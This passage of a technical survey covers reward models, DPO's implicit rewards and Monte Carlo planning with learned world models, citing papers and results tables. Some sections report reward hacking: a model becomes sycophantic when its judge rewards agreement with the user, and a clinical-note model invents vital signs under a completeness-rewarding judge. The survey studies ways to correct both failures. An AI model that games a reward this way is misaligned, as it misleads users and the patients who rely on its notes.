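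QAlign keeps β fixed, so additional computation doesn't push it toward ever more extreme answers, as it does with best-of-N. But a longer chain still converges to the tilted distribution, which makes the result worse if the reward model is badly wrong about C.

Several imperfect scores can also be combined. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give each score a weight and fit the weights on 200 questions with known answers. A weight can be negative if a score is usually wrong. They drew up to 200 answers from one of four small models and scored them with the log probabilities of all four. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over different numbers of draws:

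| Model that writes the answers | One answer | Strongest best-of-N version | Weighted scores, highest total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Much of the improvement for the weaker models probably comes from Phi-3.5-mini, which received by far the largest weight for the first two. A single answer from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than the best result for any of the other models.

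These methods need some true rewards, but ordinary samples may not include the answers that the reward model overrates. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) therefore change which answers experts label. Their "envelope sampling" starts from the distribution that training against the current reward model would produce and raises the share of its less probable answers. They prove that, if the reward model is fairly close to the truth, this choice minimizes an upper bound on the loss from training against the corrected reward model.

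In one experiment, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, so tilting the model toward the judge raised the error rate to 37.7 percent. After 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33 percent, because 97 percent of those answers were correct. With envelope sampling, half the labeled answers were wrong, and the error rate fell to 2.1 percent. Envelope sampling needed about 450 draws to label every possible answer at least once, compared with more than 14,000 from the ordinary model.

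The other experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs, so training encouraged the model to invent them. Dandapanthula and colleagues had a stronger model revise the judge's instructions on the basis of eight labeled notes, then trained the note-writing model against the revised judge:

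| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight ordinary notes labeled | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight envelope samples labeled | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The labels and quality scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra because physicians couldn't review thousands of notes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can correct one model's judgments to match another's, but it would not detect mistakes in GPT-5.6 Terra's own judgments.

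## Language models as reward models: ranking answers they cannot produce

Tilting a base model p by a reward r gives the distribution π(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to p. We can also solve this formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π(y)/p(y)] + β log Z

A trained language model π and the reference model p it started from therefore give a reward for any answer. The first term is the implicit reward. The second is impractical to compute because Z sums over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them.

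In the example with answers A, B and C, the rewards were 0, 1 and 10, and β was 1. The logs of π(y)/p(y) are −1.22, −0.22 and 8.78. Each is lower than the reward by log Z, which is 1.22, but the differences between them are correct. As with other unnormalized scores, implicit rewards for different prompts aren't comparable.

The formula applies even if π was never trained on a reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) includes a proof that a language model is always the best policy for its own implicit reward, but that reward may not match what people want.

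### Direct preference optimization

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula into a training method in 2023, called direct preference optimization (DPO). The data are prompts with two answers each, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose w over l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). A reward difference of 1 means that 73 percent of people choose w. DPO puts the implicit rewards into this expression, Z cancels, and training minimizes

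−log σ( β log [π(w)/p(w)] − β log [π(l)/p(l)] )

DPO only has to score existing answers, which an autoregressive model does in one pass per answer. It doesn't require sampling answers or training a separate reward model. But as *GIFT* (2025) notes, the normalizing constant cancels only between paired answers, so DPO can't learn from a single answer with a rating.

The alternative is an explicit reward model, which can use the same network. A transformer reads a prompt and an answer and computes a list of numbers, its hidden representation h. A language model multiplies h by a large matrix to get a score for every possible next token. An explicit reward model replaces the matrix with one list of weights u, and its reward is the number u·h. It can learn from the same pairs with the same loss, but it can't generate text because it has no next-token probabilities.

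Several studies found that explicit reward models rank unseen pairs of answers more accurately than implicit ones. One proposed reason is that an implicit reward model might have to learn to produce correct answers in order to recognize them, because raising the reward of a correct answer also raises the model's probability of writing it.

### Ranking cycles without finding any

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one is NP-hard in general. Each prompt listed the edges of a graph with ten points and at least one such cycle. The preferred answer was an ordering of the points that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected answer was one that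 doesn't.

The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 graphs and tested them on 200 new ones:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs ranked correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Cannot generate | 0 |

Each of the three training runs produced one sampled answer for each of the 1,200 graphs, so the last entry means that none of 3,600 attempts gave a correct cycle. The average probability of writing a correct cycle is therefore probably below one in 1,200. Random guessing would probably also have failed every time, because ten points have 181,440 possible cycles and a typical graph in the experiment contains very few of them.

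A theorem in the same paper explains why this is possible. Suppose a verifier must give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one. We can build such a verifier by multiplying the reference model's probability for each correct answer by exp(δ/β) and renormalizing. The implicit rewards of correct and incorrect answers then differ by exactly δ, and the total probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

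With β = 0.1, δ = 1 and a reference model that answers correctly once in 10^12 attempts, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The new model is then correct about once in 45 million attempts, which is too rare to be useful for producing answers, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

The theorem proves that such a distribution exists, but not that training will find it or that an efficient autoregressive network can represent it. Its bound is also weak when β is small. At the experiment's β of 0.01, a margin of 1 would allow a factor of e^100. The experiment is therefore better evidence about trained networks, although ranking 99.3 percent of sampled pairs is weaker than ranking every possible pair.

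### Rewording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues propose a different reason for the lower accuracy of implicit rewards, which is that they depend too much on the exact words. Suppose the answer is one word and training doubles the weight of "yes" and halves that of "no". With β = 1:

| Word | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 64% | 0.47 |
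| Certainly | 20% | 16% | −0.22 |
| No | 30% | 12% | −0.92 |
| Nope | 10% | 8% | −0.22 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes", but its reward fell because the two words compete for the same probability. Its reward also equals that of "nope", so the model has not learned whether "certainly" or "nope" is the better answer.

They prove that this always happens with one-word answers if training changes only the final matrix. The implicit model's accuracy on words outside the training pairs stays at 50 percent, the same as guessing. An explicit model can do better. One training step changes its reward for a new answer in proportion to

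h_new · (h_w − h_l)

so the reward rises if the new answer's representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. "Yes" and "certainly" have similar representations. For an implicit reward, similar products appear for every pair of token positions, but each has a coefficient that is positive if the tokens match and can be negative if they don't. Training can therefore push a paraphrase in the wrong direction.

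Experiments that trained all the parameters were consistent with this analysis. Four small models learned to favor replies that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over replies that disagreed. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2 percent of the time.

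For more realistic tests, Razin and colleagues used six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained them either on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
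| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. Both were close to guessing in the last row, so their tie there is not evidence of robustness. The implicit models had a large lead in the third row, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work.

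Two other differences between the models don't explain the gap, which remained when implicit rewards were computed without the reference model and when explicit models used the representations of every token instead of only the last. A third kind of reward model uses the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. Rewording affected it about as little as it affected the explicit models, so the weakness comes from using the probability of the answer itself, not from using a language model as a judge.

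### Ranking answers by their probability

The implicit reward can correctly rank the preferred answer above the rejected one even when the model is more likely to write the rejected one. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers the rejected answer's from 0.02 to 0.01. The implicit reward now favors the preferred answer, but the model still writes the rejected one five times as often.

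Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often the preferred answer has the higher probability, which they call ranking accuracy. Most models they tested scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets. These are the results on one of them, AlpacaFarm:

| Model | Whole-answer probability | Average log probability per token | Median for ideal training, whole answers |
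|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

The first column is below 50 percent partly because people tend to prefer longer answers, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Averaging over tokens corrects for length, but nobody knows how to sample from the averaged scores, so the second column doesn't describe what the model writes.

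The last column comes from a formula for perfect training on exact preference data. If a fraction α of people prefer answer w, then

π(w)/π(l) = p(w)/p(l) × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the last factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. Ideal training could therefore reverse the ranking even if the reference model made the rejected answer 50 times as probable as the preferred one.

In practice, DPO training rarely corrects the reference model's ranking errors. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for five passes over the data. When validation loss was lowest, the model had reversed fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. The loss measures improvement over the reference model, regardless of how that model ranked the pair. Suppose the reference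 model makes a long preferred answer e^50 times less probable than a short rejected one, and β is 0.1. The loss on this pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.0067 to reverse the order.

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) describes the same problem in terms of update size. In this example, once training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of e^40, the pair's training weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018. Learning from the pair has almost stopped, although the preferred answer is still 22,000 times less probable than the rejected one. Deng, Feng and Lei's method gives wrongly ranked pairs larger updates, and they report better ranking accuracy and better answers.

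The models in Chen and colleagues' table date from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current models. In *RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark of reward models, the implicit reward from the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B averaged 55.4, while an explicit reward model also built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.0. On a harder measure, the scores were 31.1 and 46.6. The two models were trained on different data, so the type of reward may not explain the whole difference.

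### When better ranking means better answers

Researchers usually test a language model's answers by win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer its sampled answer to a competitor's. Chen and colleagues measured both win rate and ranking accuracy while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. At first the two rose together. As the model's parameters moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. The two measures moved together more closely when the researchers changed the loss to give the reference model more influence.

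A model can improve on a pair of answers while hardly ever producing either:

| Answer | Reference model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 40% | 9% |
| Rejected | 50% | 1% |
| Nonsense | 10% | 90% |

The ranking has gone from wrong to right, and the preferred answer is now nine times as probable as the rejected one. But the win rate against the reference model, counting ties as half, is only 12 percent. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it doesn't reflect how much probability both have lost to nonsense. Chen and colleagues cite several reports of DPO lowering the probabilities of both answers.

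Zhang and Ranganath (2025) generalize this objection in *Preference learning made easy*. They require an evaluation to agree with people's preferences between individual answers and to weight each answer by how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rate, or a version that first applies an increasing function to the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because the answers it compares come from a dataset rather than from the model.

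Sampled text also shows why high probability under the base model is a poor guide to quality. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, prove that in large batches of answers from a reward-tilted model, the average log probability under the base model plus the average reward divided by β is nearly constant. So with β = 0.1, a batch whose average reward is 0.1 higher has an average log probability about 1 lower.

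### Is checking easier to learn than producing?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains an explicit reward model on preference pairs, then uses it to judge answers that the language model samples during training. This often gives better results than direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is odd, because the reward model adds no new human judgments. They also prove that if the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit one can express the same rewards, perfect optimization leads to the same policy either way.

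Their experiments still found a difference. They trained Pythia models to summarize posts, using DPO throughout so that the optimizer couldn't explain the result. One version learned directly from the human preferences. For the other, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences, and trained on the best and worst as a new preference pair. The second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples simply make optimization easier.

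Swamy and colleagues conclude that a good reward is often simpler than a good policy, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward. A reward model judges a finished text, while a policy's next-token probabilities depend on the expected future weight L, which sums over all possible continuations. DPO has to learn those probabilities directly from the preference pairs.

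If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking an answer is no easier than producing one. With two-word summaries, the second method gained only about 1 point. It gained nothing in another test, which scored summaries with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words they share, in order, with a human-written summary. To check this, a network would have to predict the human summary, and it could then output that summary as its answer.

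Razin and colleagues found a counterexample to part of this account. Finding Hamiltonian cycles is much harder than checking them, yet in their experiment the implicit reward model was at least as accurate as the explicit one. They accept that the difficulty of producing answers may explain why reinforcement learning beats DPO, but not why implicit rewards rank pairs less accurately. They add that dependence on exact words could contribute to both.

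The existing tests don't separate the explanations well. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a model that depends on them would not be at a disadvantage, and both explanations predict the result. The Hamiltonian answers all use the same ten symbols, so wording could not cause a problem. Both reward models also scored near 100 percent on that test, which could hide a difference in how many examples they need. The two-word test is harder to explain by wording alone, since Razin and colleagues' theorem is about one-word answers, but that test measured win rates rather than ranking accuracy.

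A decisive experiment would vary the two factors separately:

| Task | If checking is easier to learn | If wording is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, hard to produce, fixed symbols | Explicit rewards do better | No difference |
| Equally easy to check and produce, varied wording | No difference | Explicit rewards do better |

It would need to use small as well as large training sets, and to measure both ranking accuracy and the quality of answers sampled after reinforcement learning.

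Other evidence is indirect. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a theorem in which, with n examples, a verifier's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the shortfall of a policy that imitates varied experts shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. That supports Swamy and colleagues, but it concerns imitation, not preference pairs. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning worked better when a language model wrote programs to check solutions than when it wrote the reference answers. This shows that checking can be easier in practice, but it doesn't compare implicit and explicit rewards. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, reinforcement learning on fresh samples beat DPO by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 7 at 14 billion. But the fresh samples came with reliable new labels, which Swamy and colleagues' method doesn't have.

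DPO may also fail for a reason that neither side tested. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, and its implicit rewards for the three answers can only be close to a, −a and 0, for some number a. If most of the data compare the first answer with the third, training makes a positive because the first is better. This also gives the second answer, the best of the three, the lowest implicit reward.

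Ranking accuracy alone might not settle which reward is better for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model's ranking accuracy can be only weakly related to the quality of the language model trained on it. Suppose an excellent answer has probability 0.001 and reward 1, a mediocre one has probability 0.3 and reward 0.5, and all others have reward 0. In a simple policy-gradient model, the language model's score for an answer grows in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, so at first the mediocre answer's score grows about 120 times as fast as the excellent one's. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of 0 would rank pairs less accurately, but could lead the language model to the excellent answer sooner.

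## Monte Carlo planning with learned models

A planner chooses an action by predicting what would follow from each option. Unlike a chess move, a robot's step can have several outcomes, because its foot may slip. The value of such an action is an expected value, which the planner can estimate by simulating many futures that begin with the action and averaging their rewards.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) gives most of these simulations to promising actions. It stores the situations it has simulated in a tree, with a visit count and an average reward for each action. Each simulation has four steps:

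1. Start from the current situation, repeatedly choose an action, and let the model draw what happens next.
2. On reaching a situation that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. Continue with simple, often random, actions to the end.
4. Use the total reward to update the averages of the actions chosen inside the tree.

A common rule picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + c √(ln N / n)

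where N is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and c is a constant. Suppose action A has averaged 0.6 in 90 tries and action B 0.5 in 10 tries. With c = 1, A gets 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and B gets 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next simulation tries B. Like other Monte Carlo estimates, these averages need a model that samples outcomes but not their probabilities.

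### Planning with a hidden state

Often the planner can't observe the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes such problems with a hidden state and observations that give partial information about it. The planner keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying each state's probability by the probability of the new observation in that state, so the planner needs a model that can score observations.

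Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* avoids this calculation with a planner called POMCP. Suppose a prize is behind the left or the right door, and a sensor names the correct door 85 percent of the time. The planner represents its belief by 1,000 imagined states, 500 with the prize on the left and 500 with it on the right. When the sensor reads "left", the planner runs the simulator from each imagined state and keeps those whose simulated reading is also "left". About 425 states with the prize on the left and 75 with it on the right remain, so the planner now believes the prize is on the left with 85 percent probability.

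Each branch of POMCP's search tree stands for a sequence of actions and observations, and stores the states from the simulations that produced that sequence. Silver and Veness prove that the estimated values converge to the best achievable values if the starting belief is correct. They also apply POMCP to a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, using only a simulator.

### When every observation is new

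Now suppose the sensor returns 0 if the prize is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. No two simulated readings are equal, so every simulation starts a new branch and the tree never gets deeper than one step.

*Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) first tries limiting the number of branches, so that later simulations have to reuse existing branches. This makes the tree deeper, but each branch still contains only the one state that produced its observation.

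Suppose a simulation with the prize on the left produces a reading of 0.2, which starts a branch. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 100, and opening the wrong one gives -100. Every later simulation in this branch restarts from the same state, so opening the left door always gives 100 in these simulations. But a reading of 0.2 is weak evidence that the prize is on the left. Its density is 0.391 if the prize is on the left and 0.290 if it is on the right, so the left door is correct only 57 percent of the time and opening it has an expected reward of about 15.

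POMCPOW adds each simulated state that reaches a branch to that branch's collection and weights it by the probability density of the branch's reading given that state. If 50 left states and 50 right states arrive, their total weights are 19.6 and 14.5. The planner then draws a state in proportion to its weight and continues from there, so it continues from a left state 57 percent of the time. The average reward for opening the left door is then 15, which is correct.

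The mistake matters most when there is a fee for information. Suppose the planner can take one reading before choosing a door, either from a free sensor or, for a fee of 5, from one with a tenth of the noise. With one state per branch, either reading seems to reveal the correct door, so the free sensor looks worth 100 and the better one 95. In fact, the free sensor leads to the correct door 69 percent of the time, which makes it worth 38, while the better one is almost always right and is worth 95.

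Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that more computation doesn't help a slightly modified version of the planner without weights. Its values converge to those of a problem in which the whole state becomes visible after one step.

They also compared planners on benchmark tasks, with one second of computation per step. These are average rewards over 1,000 runs:

| Task | POMCPOW | PFT-DPW | POMCP with limited branching | DESPOT | POMCP with rounded observations |
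|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 56.1 | 57.2 | −7.3 | −6.8 | 61.1 |
| Submarine hunt | 69.2 | 77.4 | 28.3 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Chasing a moving target | 29.3 | 27.2 | 16.4 | Not reported | 14.7 |
| Changing lanes in traffic | 30.9 | 21.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | Not reported |

PFT-DPW also weights states by the observation density, but simulates whole beliefs instead of single states. DESPOT, an earlier planner, uses no weights.

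In Light Dark, an agent has to stop at position 0 on a line, but its sensor is accurate only near position 10, so the best plan is to visit position 10 first. The planners without weights headed straight for 0, except for the version of POMCP that rounded its observations to a limited set of values. Rounding worked for this single reading but not for the eight range measurements in the submarine hunt. DESPOT did best at changing lanes, where the planner learns about other drivers without taking extra actions to gather information.

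POMCPOW therefore needs a model it can sample from and one that gives the probability density of an observation. Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that standard tracking software for robots already needs this density, and they doubt that any tree planner can work without some measure of how well a state fits the observations. *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces* (Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg, 2019) later proved that a simplified planner that weights states by this density estimates values accurately with high probability.

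### Learning to score observations

Camera images make both approaches difficult, because a simulated image practically never matches the real one and the density of an image is hard to model. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a classifier that gives the probability of each state for a given image.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of red and green traffic lights gives an image a 90 percent chance of showing green. By Bayes' rule, the image is nine times as probable under green as under red. If a car's planner previously assigned green a probability of 20 percent, the updated probability is (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 69 percent. The classifier has to normalize over only two colors instead of all possible images.

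In *VOiLA*, Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues (2026) learn all the parts of the model from simulated data. One diffusion model samples the next state and another samples the observation, while a separate network gives observations unnormalized scores. The diffusion models were too slow for planning, so they trained small networks to imitate them in one pass. This raised the sampling speed from about 8,200 to 860,000 next states per second.

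The scoring network learns to pick, from a group of observations, the one that belongs to a given state. This leaves an unknown constant in its scores for each state. The belief update compares scores across states, so these constants don't cancel and the weights may be wrong, although the results suggest that the errors were tolerable.

In one test of VOiLA, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal past walls in an unknown layout. VOiLA was trained on 50,000 recorded steps from two layouts, and the robot reached its goal in at least 84 percent of trials on each of those two layouts and three new ones. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method trained on 2.6 million steps from the same two layouts, succeeded in 0, 54 and 44 percent of trials on the three new layouts. VOiLA also guided a real robot to a hidden object in all ten runs.

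### Outcomes that a world model leaves out

A world model is a network that predicts how a situation changes after an action. A Monte Carlo planner estimates an action's value by averaging over futures sampled from the model, so the estimate can be badly wrong if the samples leave out an outcome. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.98 and a loss of 100 otherwise. Its value is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02. If the model never produces the loss, the planner will estimate the value as exactly 1, however many futures it simulates, and would choose this action over a safe one with a value of 0.5. Even with an accurate model, 50 simulations would contain no loss 36 percent of the time.

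World models for robots often learn mainly from successful demonstrations. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of the robot lifting it. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, for example by releasing an object too early, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. A model further trained on its standard data still assigned values above 0.5, the threshold for predicted success, to 80 percent of 484 failures.

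Training on such failures, along with altered actions that still succeeded, reduced this share to an average of 38 percent over four runs. In the run analyzed in most detail, the share of successes that the model rated as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent, but the model still got better at telling the two apart. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, it gave the success the higher value about 74 percent of the time, up from 50 percent, which is chance. Counting only optimistic errors can mislead. On another set of tasks, the model gave a high value to only 2.5 percent of failures, but also to only about 1 percent of successes.

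Other world models leave out bad outcomes because they predict only one future. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that can cross thin ice in 10 steps or walk around it in 20. Half of its crossings end in a fall, which uses up the full 50 steps of the episode, so crossing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average. A model trained with squared error predicts the average of the possible next states, which here lies between standing on the ice and being in the water. A planner that evaluates this average state does not account for the fall. Averaging the step counts of the two outcomes would have given the correct 30.

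Chowdhury and colleagues add a network that turns the single prediction into eight sampled futures, and their planner had the highest average success rate on nine tasks with irreversible outcomes. Eight futures are enough to reveal a 50 percent risk, but they would miss a 2 percent risk 85 percent of the time. Situations just before a random outcome were also rare in the data. The researchers used the simulator's records of the agent's position to show these situations more often in training, which required someone to know where the danger was.

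Testing a learned model on random play may not reveal that it is missing a rule. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) expresses the danger as the loss from planning with the faulty model times (1 − rarity)^N, where rarity is how often the missing rule matters in random play and N is the number of tests. If the rule matters in 1 percent of random plays, 100 tests will miss it 37 percent of the time. The planner may then exploit the error in every game, because it doesn't choose its actions at random.

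### How search selects overrated actions

Planners tend to choose actions whose value the model overestimates, even if the model is right on average. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, although that action is still worth 0. With 10,000 actions, the highest estimate will be about 3.9 on average. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and *SAFER* (2026) applies it to planning for self-driving cars.

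More simulations per action reduce only the errors that come from chance. MCTS keeps simulating actions that look good, so the effect of a few lucky simulations soon averages out. But if the model never produces the loss of 100, further simulations keep returning the value of 1. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) likewise notes that extra simulations of one action reduce the variance of its estimate but not the bias, and that comparing more actions makes over-optimism more likely.

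Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example*, measured what happens during a longer search. They used the cross-entropy method, which draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. In a task with two rooms joined by a door, the researchers carried out the plan after every round:

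| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The model's predicted distance to the goal fell throughout planning. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent.

The model's own predictions gave no way to tell good plans from bad ones, so Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the robot's total movement from each pair of successive predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred movement. This raised the success rate on the two-room task from 39 to 76 percent and added at most 3.1 percent to planning time.

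Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found that the same model can be a useful judge of some plans and useless for others. At each of 300 points in a simulated maze, they carried out eight plans from each of three sources and compared the results with the model's predictions:

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation between predicted and actual error | Model chose the best of eight | Actual error of the chosen plan |
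|---|---|---|---|
| Long search against the model | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| A sampler trained to propose plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

Random choice would find the best plan 12.5 percent of the time. The model ranked recorded actions best, but those actions weren't chosen to reach the goal, so even the better ones ended far from it. In a larger test, choosing among 100 proposals from the trained sampler gave an average error of 20.2, compared with 22.8 for the best search length. A good sampler can therefore keep some of the scorer's errors from affecting the planner by proposing only plausible plans.

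Planning with a learned model can fail because the search misses good plans or because the model scores them too low. *Search or Scoring* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the model scored a known solution higher than everything the planner had tried. In a block-pushing task, it did in 29 of 34 failures, so the planner had not found a good plan. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model never scored the known solution higher. There, averaging 30 similar demonstrations without using the model solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) also attributes part of the reported failures to search, because a different way of sampling actions beat the released planner in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

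*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) describes experiments in which two obvious remedies did not help. Planning with a model that had half the prediction error of another was no better, and penalizing actions about which the model was uncertain increased collisions. A separate network trained on actual outcomes did reduce collisions.

### Planning with scores for whole trajectories

Some planners have no simulator and can only score a complete trajectory (a sequence of states and actions). Dai and Du describe adding an energy for plausible robot movements to energies for reaching a destination and avoiding obstacles. The planner then looks for a trajectory with low total energy. It can follow the gradient downhill without knowing the normalizing constant.

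A model's most probable (lowest-energy) trajectory can be one that it would almost never generate. Suppose a model predicts that a delivery robot goes straight with probability 0.6 at each of 20 steps and otherwise swerves. The most probable trajectory has no swerves, but its probability is only 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. Sampled trajectories have eight swerves on average. If each swerve adds a second, the expected delay is eight seconds, while the most probable trajectory has no delay.

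A planner that minimizes energy may also find the false low-energy regions far from the data that training with short chains leaves behind.

Guided diffusion is closer to sampling. A diffusion model trained on recorded trajectories starts from noise, and the planner adds the gradient of a reward at each denoising step. Sampling from the reward-tilted distribution would require the gradient of log L, where L is the average of exp(reward/β) over the clean trajectories that could have produced the noisy one. A common shortcut uses a single estimate of the reward instead. With β = 1, if half of those trajectories have a reward of 0 and half have a reward of 10, log L is 9.3, while the average reward is 5. Multiplying the guidance by a large factor moves the result further toward high rewards and away from trajectories the model would normally produce.

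| Planner | What the model has to sample | What the model has to score |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS with a visible state | Next states | Nothing |
| POMCP | Next states and observations | Nothing |
| POMCPOW and VOiLA | Next states and observations | Observations, given a state |
| Energy minimization | Nothing | Whole trajectories, up to a constant |
| Guided diffusion | Trajectories, by denoising | Nothing, but the reward needs a gradient |

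### Is conditioned sampling a kind of search?

One argument is that sampling from a conditioned model is equivalent to searching with a penalty for improbable actions. The reward-tilted distribution maximizes expected reward under such a penalty, and conditioning on success is a special case of reward tilting. If the two are equivalent, the dangers of powerful search should also apply to conditioning.

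But this maximization chooses a whole distribution, whereas a search program returns one object. Suppose we want a 600-token essay in praise of a company. Drawing five essays from a language model and keeping the most positive one will probably give a readable text. Searching all possible texts for the best combination of positive sentiment and log probability may give a text that just repeats the word "good".

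Repetitive text can be more probable than any particular ordinary essay. If each token of a 600-token essay has a typical probability of 0.1, the essay has a probability of about 10^(−600). Suppose the model starts repeating "good" with probability 10^(−20) and then continues with probability 0.9 per token. A repetitive text of the same length then has a probability of about 10^(−47). But a sampler would practically never produce it, just as sampling white noise practically never gives silence.

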